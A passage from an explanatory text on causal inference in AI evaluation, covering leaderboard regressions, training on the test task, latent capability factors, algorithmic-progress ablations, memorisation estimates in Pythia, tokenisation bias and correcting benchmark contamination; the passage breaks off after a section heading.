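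A developer could run an unchanged model for two months, receive longer tasks in the second month, and get a chart wrongly showing that the model's sensitivity to task length had changed. Quintero and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the distributions, functional ANOVA will misattribute the change for at least some outcome functions whenever the two distributions of features differ. The error arises because the centring uses the distribution of the data. For discrete features, they show that, under regularity conditions, a method avoids the error in general only if its components do not depend on that distribution. They conjecture the same for continuous features. Using a fixed reference distribution may require predictions for combinations of features that never occur, for which a fitted model's output can be meaningless.

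### What turns the accounting into a causal claim

The split into +2.25 and −1.35 is accounting and requires only correct counts. It becomes a causal claim when somebody uses it to predict what would happen under a different choice. If a manager sees misconduct rise from 3.6% to 4.5% and proposes going back to version A, then judging by the decomposition, this would be a mistake, because version A would produce 6.0% misconduct on the current tasks. That advice is sound only if 6.0% is a good estimate of version A's actual misconduct rate on those tasks.

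That requires the tasks within each group to be comparable across the two periods, apart from the version that handled them. This is the exchangeability condition applied to each group, and the short and long agentic tasks showed how it can fail. For their method, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the analyst knows the causal graph and observes every variable in it. They also need overlap, meaning that every kind of task in the new data also occurs in the old. If customers began sending day-long projects only after version B came out, reweighting the old logs cannot show how version A would have handled them.

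The rates must also stay the same when the shares change. Budhathoki and colleagues express this as the requirement that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. This requirement would not hold if, for example, human reviewers kept misconduct in agentic tasks low while those tasks were rare, but could not keep up once they made up half of all tasks. The higher share would then raise the rate, so the change could not be correctly split into separate effects of shares and rates.

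How to interpret the composition effect depends on why the shares changed. If users gave version B more agentic work because it was better at such work, the release caused the shift, and the 2.25 points are part of the release's effect, mediated by the users' choices. If the company happened to open its agentic product to more customers in the same month, the shift has nothing to do with the model, and attributing the whole rise of 0.9 points to version B would ignore a confounder. The shares and rates are identical in both cases, so the company has to look at other evidence, such as the date of the product launch, to tell which is true.

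An evaluator can replace several of these assumptions with a measurement by drawing tasks at random from the current log and running both versions on them. Because both versions run on the same tasks, the comparison does not depend on how the tasks are grouped. If the replay is realistic, it measures the effect of the whole replacement on current tasks.

The engineer still does not know which difference between the versions lowered the rates. Regrouping the logs cannot show this, because nobody has trained the comparison model needed to find out, so the logs contain none of its outputs.

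## Comparisons across many models

The engineer may find a close substitute for the missing comparison model among models that other people have trained. Public leaderboards list scores for thousands of models, and a researcher can search them for models that differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise similar. These data are observational, because developers chose how to train each model. How well the data support a causal conclusion depends on why the developers made those choices and how many separate choices the listed models reflect.

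### Regression on compute, date and family

The standard tool is a regression such as

score = a + b log C + cD + family constant + error

where C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that went into training, and D is the release date. Each model family, such as Meta's Llama 2, has its own constant. The coefficient b describes how much better models with more compute score, among models of the same family and date. That is enough to forecast the next model's score if developers carry on as before. Reading b as the effect of adding compute and changing nothing else requires exchangeability, which is doubtful because developers who buy more compute often pay for better data too.

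The date coefficient is harder to interpret causally, because nobody can intervene on a date. It stands for everything developers changed over time that the analyst did not record. It is also hard to separate from the effect of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. If every model lay exactly on that trend, any division of the improvement between compute and date would fit the scores equally well. The estimated date coefficient therefore depends on models off the trend, such as small models released late, and these may be unusual in other ways. Family constants remove whatever the models in a family have in common, but those models tend to be released at about the same time, so little variation in date remains.

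The number of models on a leaderboard also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Many are fine-tuned versions of a few base models (models that have been through only pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training), and they inherit the base model's data, architecture and flaws. If n models fall into groups of size m, and the scores of two models in the same group have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

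n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 1,500 models descended equally from four base models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to eight. The loss is smaller for questions about things that vary among the descendants of one base model, such as whether the fine-tuning data included maths problems.

Adding more models can make an estimate worse. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They hid some scores of models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and tried to reconstruct them. Their errors were notably smaller when they used data from only these models than when they used the whole leaderboard.

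Models in the same family tend to resemble each other, so analysts often cluster standard errors by family, which treats the family as the unit of evidence. This does not help if many families adopt the same practice at about the same time.

### Training on the test task

Something like this seems to have happened in late 2023. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks to decide how to train a model. This differs from contamination, in which test questions get into the training data. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Around late 2023, technical reports began to mention such practices. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction-response examples into pretraining. The developers of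 Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models from 2021 to mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them at November 2023. They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Their regression was

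A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, r is the score from random guessing, c is the point on the compute scale below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than random guessing made double-digit gains. The gap between old and new models shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

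They also reproduced the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same data removed the difference.

Changing the question format gives better evidence about what the newer models had learned. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in "cloze" form. The model never sees a list of options, and the option it rates as the most probable continuation counts as its answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in this form, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice. Putting MMLU into cloze form reduced their lead there to under a point. Memorised answers should have helped in both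 forms, so the newer models probably led on MMLU because they were better at multiple choice, rather than because they knew much more.

When the researchers divided the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This gap also disappeared after the common fine-tuning. The regression alone could have led a reader of the leaderboard to infer that Chinese text improves mathematical reasoning. The language groups overlap considerably with the date groups, so this check is only partly independent.

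The common fine-tuning also changed rankings, moving models on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at any given compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far models released after November 2023 had raised the best score available for a given amount of compute. Common fine-tuning reduced this measure of progress from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The newer models could still bring users considerable benefit. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

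### What happened to "emergent" abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones improve sharply, so that results from small models give no basis for forecasting the improvement. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K both followed this pattern. As the older models were fine-tuned on more task data, the point in the regression where improvement begins, c, moved to smaller scales.

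On MMLU, c fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs after 64,000 examples, roughly from the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. A straight line in log compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Results on GSM8K changed in the same way but required more data. After 320,000 examples, c had fallen from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the straight line accounted for 86% of the variation, up from 52%.

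All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain emergence on MMLU, though other researchers had argued that emergence is an artefact of such scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, and still saw a sharp improvement. The scale at which the ability appears depends on training data as well as compute, so a jump on a plot of many models is weak evidence that size alone caused it.

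### What the adjustment assumes

To interpret their results causally, the researchers assume that a model's recency N influences both its compute C and the amount of test-task training T, and that all three influence accuracy. Compute may also influence T. Outsiders cannot observe T, but by fine-tuning every model on the same data they can try to set it to a common value t. Before and after fine-tuning, accuracy is then

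A = f(C) + ψN + γT + ε

A′ = f(C) + ψN + γt + ε′

Here ψ is the direct effect of recency, meaning everything newer models gained at a given level of compute other than through test-task training. Because γt is the same for all models, a regression of A′ on compute and recency estimates ψ. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes ψN and leaves γ(T − t) plus noise, which gives the part of the advantage that came through test-task training.

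The mediated effect was 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The direct effect was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Given that standard error, the direct effect on GSM8K could be about six points in either direction, or about a third of the original gap. The study shows that test-task training accounted for a large part of the newer models' advantage on GSM8K, but not that it accounted for all of it.

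The equations also hold only if fine-tuning brings every model to the same T. This can happen only if test-task training saturates, so that a model with a head start gains nothing from more of it. The older models caught up after fine-tuning, which is some evidence of saturation, but they could also have caught up because fine-tuning damaged the newer models. Accuracy fell after fine-tuning for the newer models Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, two OLMo models and Qwen 2, and the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each training update) for these. As a check, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU without changing the older models' settings. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result on that benchmark.

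A further assumption is that fine-tuning a finished base model resembles what developers do when they put similar data into pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right only 52% and 53% of the time, close to chance. But with 56 models and only two features, a classifier could easily miss a real difference.

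The fine-tuning may have equalised more than familiarity with the test format, because working through 600,000 maths problems probably also teaches a model some mathematics. If so, the newer models' higher GSM8K scores reflected real skill, which the older models could acquire from the same data. The cloze experiment separates format from knowledge on MMLU, but the study has no equivalent for GSM8K. The adjusted score is more useful for judging whether pretraining methods had improved, but someone choosing a model for maths homework would want the unadjusted one.

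The researchers applied the same fine-tuned models to five harder benchmarks, with mixed results.

| Benchmark | Gap at equal compute, before (points) | Gap after common fine-tuning (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
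| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the task data were less relevant to MMLU-Pro and MATH. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to a non-significant 1.6. Their explanation is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the method, because the adjusted scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a gap that survives fine-tuning means that newer models are better or that the fine-tuning data did not match the task.

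The procedure took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the researchers acknowledge that evaluators may lack the computing power or suitable data, and that correcting for training on a developer's proprietary task data would be difficult. Evaluators must also be able to fine-tune the models, which rules out many commercial systems.

### Latent factors and model size

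A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores, tries to account for such correlations with a few latent factors, quantities that nobody observes directly. In the simplest version, the score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼz + eⱼ

where z is the latent factor, λⱼ is the strength of its connection to the benchmark, and eⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. It is tempting to treat such factors as the causes of the scores, so that improving "reasoning" would raise every benchmark connected to it.

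Differences in model size could explain the correlations more simply. Suppose that model size accounts for half the variance in each of two benchmark scores, and that the scores are unrelated among models of equal size. Across all the models, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.5, and factor analysis will find a common factor that reflects only size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this happens in practice. Latent factor models from psychology do not account for model size, because human populations have nothing comparable, so in Kearns's view the capabilities they extract are often proxies for the number of parameters.

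Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this approach removed a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size. It also fitted better than ordinary factor models by measures that penalise complexity, and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than scaling-law models did.

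Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that, in an ordinary factor analysis of Kearns's data, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the benchmarks shared and correlated with parameter count. After Kearns subtracted the score that a scaling law would predict for each model's size, the average correlation between test items fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

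Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. He took 96 model configurations from the July 2026 leaderboard of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, each with scores on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning or effort setting, so a single base model can appear several times. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Subtracting the date trend from every score reduced the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. This was just short of the 15 points he had specified in advance, so he reports that the prediction failed.

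The number of factors also depends on the method. Four of the twelve benchmarks, the economic ones, were meant to represent paid professional work or agentic tasks. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, all twelve shared one factor and the economic ones had no separate factor. When he predicted scores on a left-out economic benchmark, three factors did better than one with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. With linear methods, three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks, so the advantage doesn't show a separate economic capability.

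Adjusting for size or date doesn't settle what causes what. Zhu points out that the date trend includes real progress, and the same is true of size if larger models really are more capable. Adjusting for either one therefore removes part of the capability along with the confounder. The factor model also fits equally well whether size raises one general ability that lifts every score or raises each score separately. The two cases would differ in what happens when a developer improves one skill in a model of fixed size, but that can't be tested with a static table of correlations.

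### A causal graph from a leaderboard

Jin and colleagues tried to infer from leaderboard scores which capabilities influence which others. A strong base model can raise all the capabilities of the models fine-tuned from it, so they treat the base model as a confounder and compare models that share the same base. The paper covers over 1,500 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

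The method has two equations. The first, x = Gz, makes a model's benchmark scores x a weighted mixture of a few capabilities z. The second makes each capability depend on those before it in a causal graph:

zᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢzⱼ + eᵢ

The sum runs over the capabilities with an arrow into capability i, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of each arrow. The term eᵢ is an independent source of variation, such as a fine-tuning choice that directly affects only that capability. If an arrow runs from A to B, an intervention that improves A should also change B, but an intervention on B should not change A.

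With one base model, many combinations of mixture and graph would fit the same scores. Jin and colleagues assume that the mixture G and the arrangement of the arrows are the same for every base model, while the strengths of the arrows can differ. These differences allow their algorithm to separate the mixture from the graph. It tries the possible orderings and keeps the one that comes closest to satisfying the assumptions.

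Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting graph in a web post with the same title. They derived it from the descendants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The first capability correlated with benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge, the second with instruction-following and the third with hard maths problems. The arrows run from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning.

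The arrows in the graph depend on the assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Fine-tuners often use datasets that contain both instructions and maths problems, and a better dataset could raise both capabilities without either influencing the other. Comparing descendants of the same base model does not remove this confounder. Jin and colleagues allow the sources of variation to be somewhat dependent and look for the solution with the least dependence, but finding little remaining dependence would show only that the equations fit. The assumption of a common mixture also failed for part of the data. Among the eight most-used base models, the descendants of five showed roughly the same pattern of scores. The researchers left out the other three (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B), so the graph describes a selected group of base models.

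Even if every assumption holds, each capability the method identifies may be mixed with those before it in the order, so what the researchers call instruction-following could include some general problem-solving. They name the capabilities by their correlations with benchmarks, and the names are not always stable. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. They conclude that the first arrow is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the second, from instruction-following to maths.

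They also tested the second arrow with a small intervention. They fine-tuned three base models on about 500 instruction examples from the IFEval benchmark and reported a "non-negligible gain" on hard maths problems. This supports the predicted direction, but almost any fine-tuning might have helped the models give answers in a form that the grader accepts. The researchers suggest that some maths gains after fine-tuning may come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematics.

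A stronger experiment would randomly assign copies of one base model to fine-tuning on instructions without maths, or on an equal amount of unrelated text as a placebo. If the causal arrow from instruction-following to maths is right, the first group's maths capability should rise by about the strength of the arrow times the group's gain in instruction-following. Training another group only on maths should leave instruction-following unchanged. Grading the maths answers regardless of format would show whether the models had become better at maths or only at presenting it. The experiment would need several random seeds and base models to distinguish a real effect from variation between training runs.

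### A faster trend after April 2024

Date can also enter an analysis as a turning point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. An analyst can describe such a change with a broken line:

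S(t) = a + bt + d max(0, t − t₀)

S is the best score so far, t₀ is the date of the break, b is the earlier slope and d is the increase in slope. If the analyst chooses the t₀ that best fits the data, the usual standard error for d will be too small because it ignores the search over dates.

The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Unreleased reasoning models could not have raised the published scores of spring 2024. This does not rule out a connection, because the date of the break is uncertain.

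Treating d as the effect of reasoning models assumes that the best score would otherwise have continued along the old line. Developers also changed their data, compute spending and use of benchmarks over this period, and any of these could have changed the slope. Reasoning training often uses maths and programming problems with checkable answers, which resemble many benchmark questions, so part of its contribution could come from training on the test task. How the index is constructed also matters, because a one-point gain near the top of the scale need not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain near the bottom.

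The plot has only one frontier and one break, so adding more models to it does not provide a comparison group. Benchmarks on which long reasoning helps little could serve as one. If progress on those sped up just as much, reasoning models would be an unlikely explanation for the break. Models without reasoning training are a less reliable comparison, because developers choose which models receive it and may train the others on text that reasoning models wrote. Zhu's leaderboard lists some models at several effort settings. Comparing these would hold the model's weights fixed, but it would measure the benefit of thinking longer, which is only part of what reasoning training provides.

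### Rebuilding an estimate of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is one of the few areas where researchers can check a comparison across models against experiments. They measure it by how much less compute a newer training method needs to match an older one. If the old method needs compute C and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of historical language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues start from this analysis.

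They tried to account for that figure by ablation. Starting with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, they replaced individual components with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a factor of two difference in compute. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimate from the literature that the rest add less than another factor of ten. At small scale they could therefore account for a gain of under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

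Together, the components improved on an LSTM, an older type of network, by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the gains measured in separate ablations gives 21.7. Combining separately measured effects can therefore overstate what the changes achieve together.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers fitted curves to these results and extended them to 2023 levels of compute. They then added the calculated benefit of Chinchilla scaling, which is a better balance between model size and training data. This gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

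This changes the meaning of the date coefficient. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one grows with compute C as Cᵏ, for some constant k. If developers increase compute 4.1-fold per year, the measured gain grows by a factor of 4.1ᵏ per year, or about 1.5 if k is 0.3. A regression on date would then show steady algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a new method. The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison, since the advantage over a method that scales equally well would not grow.

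The experiments used models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so the figure of 3,360 relies on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also say that their Chinchilla calculation is not causal evidence, because it is unclear which balance many developers used. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the observational estimate of 22,000. They left out better tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens) and better data as too uncertain. These might contribute up to a factor of five if their gains multiplied fully, but the ablations give reason to doubt that they would. The observational estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could lower it by about a factor of ten, to below their own total.

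## Comparisons inside a single training run

Two models on a leaderboard usually come from different developers and have different training data and release dates. Comparing two texts from one model's training data avoids these differences, because the same model learned from both. Developers usually shuffle the texts before training and hold some back for validation, so chance determines whether the model trains on a given text early, late or never. An ordinary training run is therefore a natural experiment, in which something other than the researcher assigns the treatment nearly at random. The treatment is training on a particular text, and the held-back texts are the control group.

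Lesci and colleagues use the term "counterfactual memorisation" for the effect of this treatment on the model's prediction of the same text. A common alternative counts a text as memorised if the model can reproduce it from its opening. This assumes that the model could not have produced the text without training on it, which is reasonable for a long random string but not for a predictable sentence. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) report in *Train Once, Answer All* that their model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word, although none of them appeared in that exact form in its training data.

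### Difference-in-differences

The outcome is the log-likelihood of a text, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For one batch of training texts, T₀ is the average log-likelihood at the last checkpoint before the model trains on them, and T₁ is the average at a later checkpoint. H₀ and H₁ are the averages for the held-out texts at the same two checkpoints. The missing quantity is T*, the average the batch would have had at the later checkpoint if the model had not trained on it.

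The subtraction described earlier uses H₁ for T*, which requires the two groups of texts to be equally hard to predict. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, replaces that requirement with two weaker ones:

- No anticipation: training on a batch has no effect before it happens, so T₀ shows how well the model predicts those texts without having trained on them.
- Parallel trends: without that training, the batch's average would have changed by the same amount as the held-out average.

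Together they give T* = T₀ + (H₁ − H₀). The estimated effect, T₁ − T*, is then

(T₁ − T₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

Here is an invented example.

| Texts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −50.0 | −49.4 | +0.6 |
| Held-out texts | −49.8 | −49.6 | +0.2 |

The model improved by 0.6 on the batch, but it also improved by 0.2 on texts it never trained on, because it was getting better at language in general. Subtracting this general improvement gives an estimated effect of 0.4, which makes a text about 1.5 times as probable. Comparing only the "after" column would give 0.2, which is too low because the batch was harder to predict from the start.

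The parallel trends assumption can fail. If the held-out texts were mostly computer code and the model was learning code quickly between the two checkpoints, H₁ − H₀ would exceed what the batch would have gained anyway, and the estimate would be too low. A researcher can partly check the assumption by looking at whether the two groups rose together across earlier checkpoints.

Difference-in-differences also tends to be more precise than the simple comparison. If each group contains n texts whose log-likelihoods have variance σ², the simple comparison has variance 2σ²/n. The difference-in-differences has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints. This is smaller whenever ρ is above 0.5. Texts differ greatly in difficulty and mostly keep their rank, so ρ should be high. If ρ is 0.95, the variance is a tenth of that of the simple comparison.

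The estimate holds only for the average of a batch, because parallel trends is an assumption about averages. The model might have improved a lot on one text without training on it, because that text resembles many others, but not at all on another. An average effect of 0.4 over a hundred texts could mean 0.4 for each, or 40 for one and nothing for the rest. This limits the estimate's use in a copyright dispute about a particular book.

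### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and training data. They used six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order. They sampled about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones and followed them across 96 checkpoints. Since the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated each run of 1,000 batches as one group, so about a hundred sampled texts represent each group of about a million. They focused on the first pass through the data because the documents repeat after step 95,000.

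Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing detectable. The effect of training on a group of batches faded over time on average, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. The 12-billion-parameter model's pattern over training closely resembled that of much smaller models, including the 410-million-parameter one, so a developer could forecast some of the pattern before paying for the large run.

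The immediate effect of a batch rose and fell with the learning rate, which in Pythia rises briefly and then declines. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training imprint a text strongly but also overwrite earlier ones, while small updates near the end do less of both. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the design identifies the effect of each group of batches, not the reason some effects are larger. Position in the data and learning rate changed together in every Pythia model, so separating their effects would require training runs with the same data order and a different learning-rate schedule.

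Pythia's developers had earlier found no link between a text's position in training and memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods. When they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared. A text can become noticeably more probable without any of its tokens becoming the model's top prediction.

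### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Besides random order, a training run provides another assignment, which is whether a subword (a word or piece of a word) is in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The developer fixes this list before training, and the model handles each subword on it as a single token. If "hello" is on the list, the model reads it as one token. Otherwise, it reads two or more, such as "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how much being on the list changes the probability that a model gives to a subword's characters. Comparing all listed subwords with all unlisted ones would be misleading, because the listed ones are more common.

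Byte-pair encoding, a popular way to build the list, starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units as a new subword. It stops at a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The 31,990th subword and the 32,010th are about equally common, but only the first gets in. A regression discontinuity design uses this by comparing cases just inside and just outside a cutoff. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

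Y = α + βk + ψW

to subwords near the cutoff. Y is the average log-probability of the subword's characters across the contexts where they occur, k is the subword's rank, and W is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The coefficient ψ is the jump at the cutoff. It estimates a causal effect if the average outcome would otherwise have changed smoothly with rank, and if the developer did not choose the cutoff with particular subwords in mind.

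The estimate used a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, log-probability rose from −10.60 outside the vocabulary to −7.72 inside. This jump of 2.88 corresponds to a roughly 17-fold higher probability. A different tokenizer, WordPiece, gave a jump of 2.51. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1, a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable with windows of under 500 subwords but settled once there were at least 1,000 on each side. Curves more flexible than a straight line gave similar results.

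A perfect model would show no effect, because it would assign the right probability to the characters however the tokenizer divided them. An untrained model that treats all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would show an effect of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000), because a sequence of two tokens is 32,000 times less probable than a single token. The effect fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of training, as expected, but then slowly grew again while the model's predictions improved. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not fully explain it.

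The estimate is local to subwords near the cutoff. The researchers argue that it may extend further, because the fitted lines are almost flat. But nobody has observed how this model would treat a very common word such as "the" if it were missing from the vocabulary. The effect was weaker in a model with a vocabulary of only 8,000, where the subwords at the cutoff are more frequent. That suggests it would also be smaller for common words, although the two models differ in the rest of their vocabulary too.

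The same design could be used with other thresholds in training. Suppose a developer keeps only documents whose quality score exceeds some value. Documents just above and just below that value are nearly alike, so comparing how well the model predicts each group would estimate how training on documents of borderline quality affects the model's predictions of them.

### Placing test items in the data on purpose

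Natural assignments limit which questions a training run can answer. They are poorly suited to showing how repetition affects memorisation, for instance, because texts that recur on the web, such as proverbs and licence notices, may also be easier to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the repetition by experiment. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, using the same English corpus within each pair, and inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into the data of one model in the pair. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens.

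With that corpus, even a single copy raised accuracy on questions from three of the benchmarks. With a corpus five times as large, the same number of copies generally led to less memorisation. Wei and colleagues also trained models with the insertions confined to part of the run. When all of them came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. This supports the recency effect in Pythia using insertions whose timing the researchers controlled, but it doesn't show whether the learning rate is responsible.

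Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant test items deliberately in order to correct inflated scores. The developer inserts some benchmark questions at known rates and keeps others out. Questions that a model trained on tend to have a suspiciously high likelihood. The planted questions show how to convert that likelihood into a probability q that any other question was in the training data. A second predictor, based on another language model, estimates the probability m that the model would have answered correctly without having seen the question. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all questions of

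qm + (1 − q)y

The formula uses the observed answer for questions that look clean and the prediction for those that look contaminated. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, including all 30 that leaked into its training data, and would have got only 15 of those 30 right without the leak. Its clean score is 65%, which the formula returns if the predictors are perfect. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 50 right out of 70, or 71%, which is too high because the leaked questions were harder than the rest.

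The researchers tested several corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on the larger corpus. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, and treated the uncontaminated twin's score as the true score. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each correction in percentage points. "Down-weighting" gives less weight to questions that look contaminated, and "combined" is the formula above.

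| Contaminated questions | No correction | Down-weighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium ones, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined correction works very well when heavy contamination is random. When the leaked questions are easy, it makes a nearly correct score much less accurate, apparently by taking away points the model would have earned anyway. When they are hard, it removes only about half the error. Randomly planted questions calibrate the detector, but they do not make the accidental leaks random. A developer who does not know which questions leaked will not know which row of the table applies.

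Just ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the detector, and Wei and colleagues found that planted Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as benchmark questions. The second predictor needed several hundred clean examples, so a developer with only ten would have to use down-weighting instead. The simulation also covers only exact copies, whereas real leaks include paraphrases.

### When training examples influence one another

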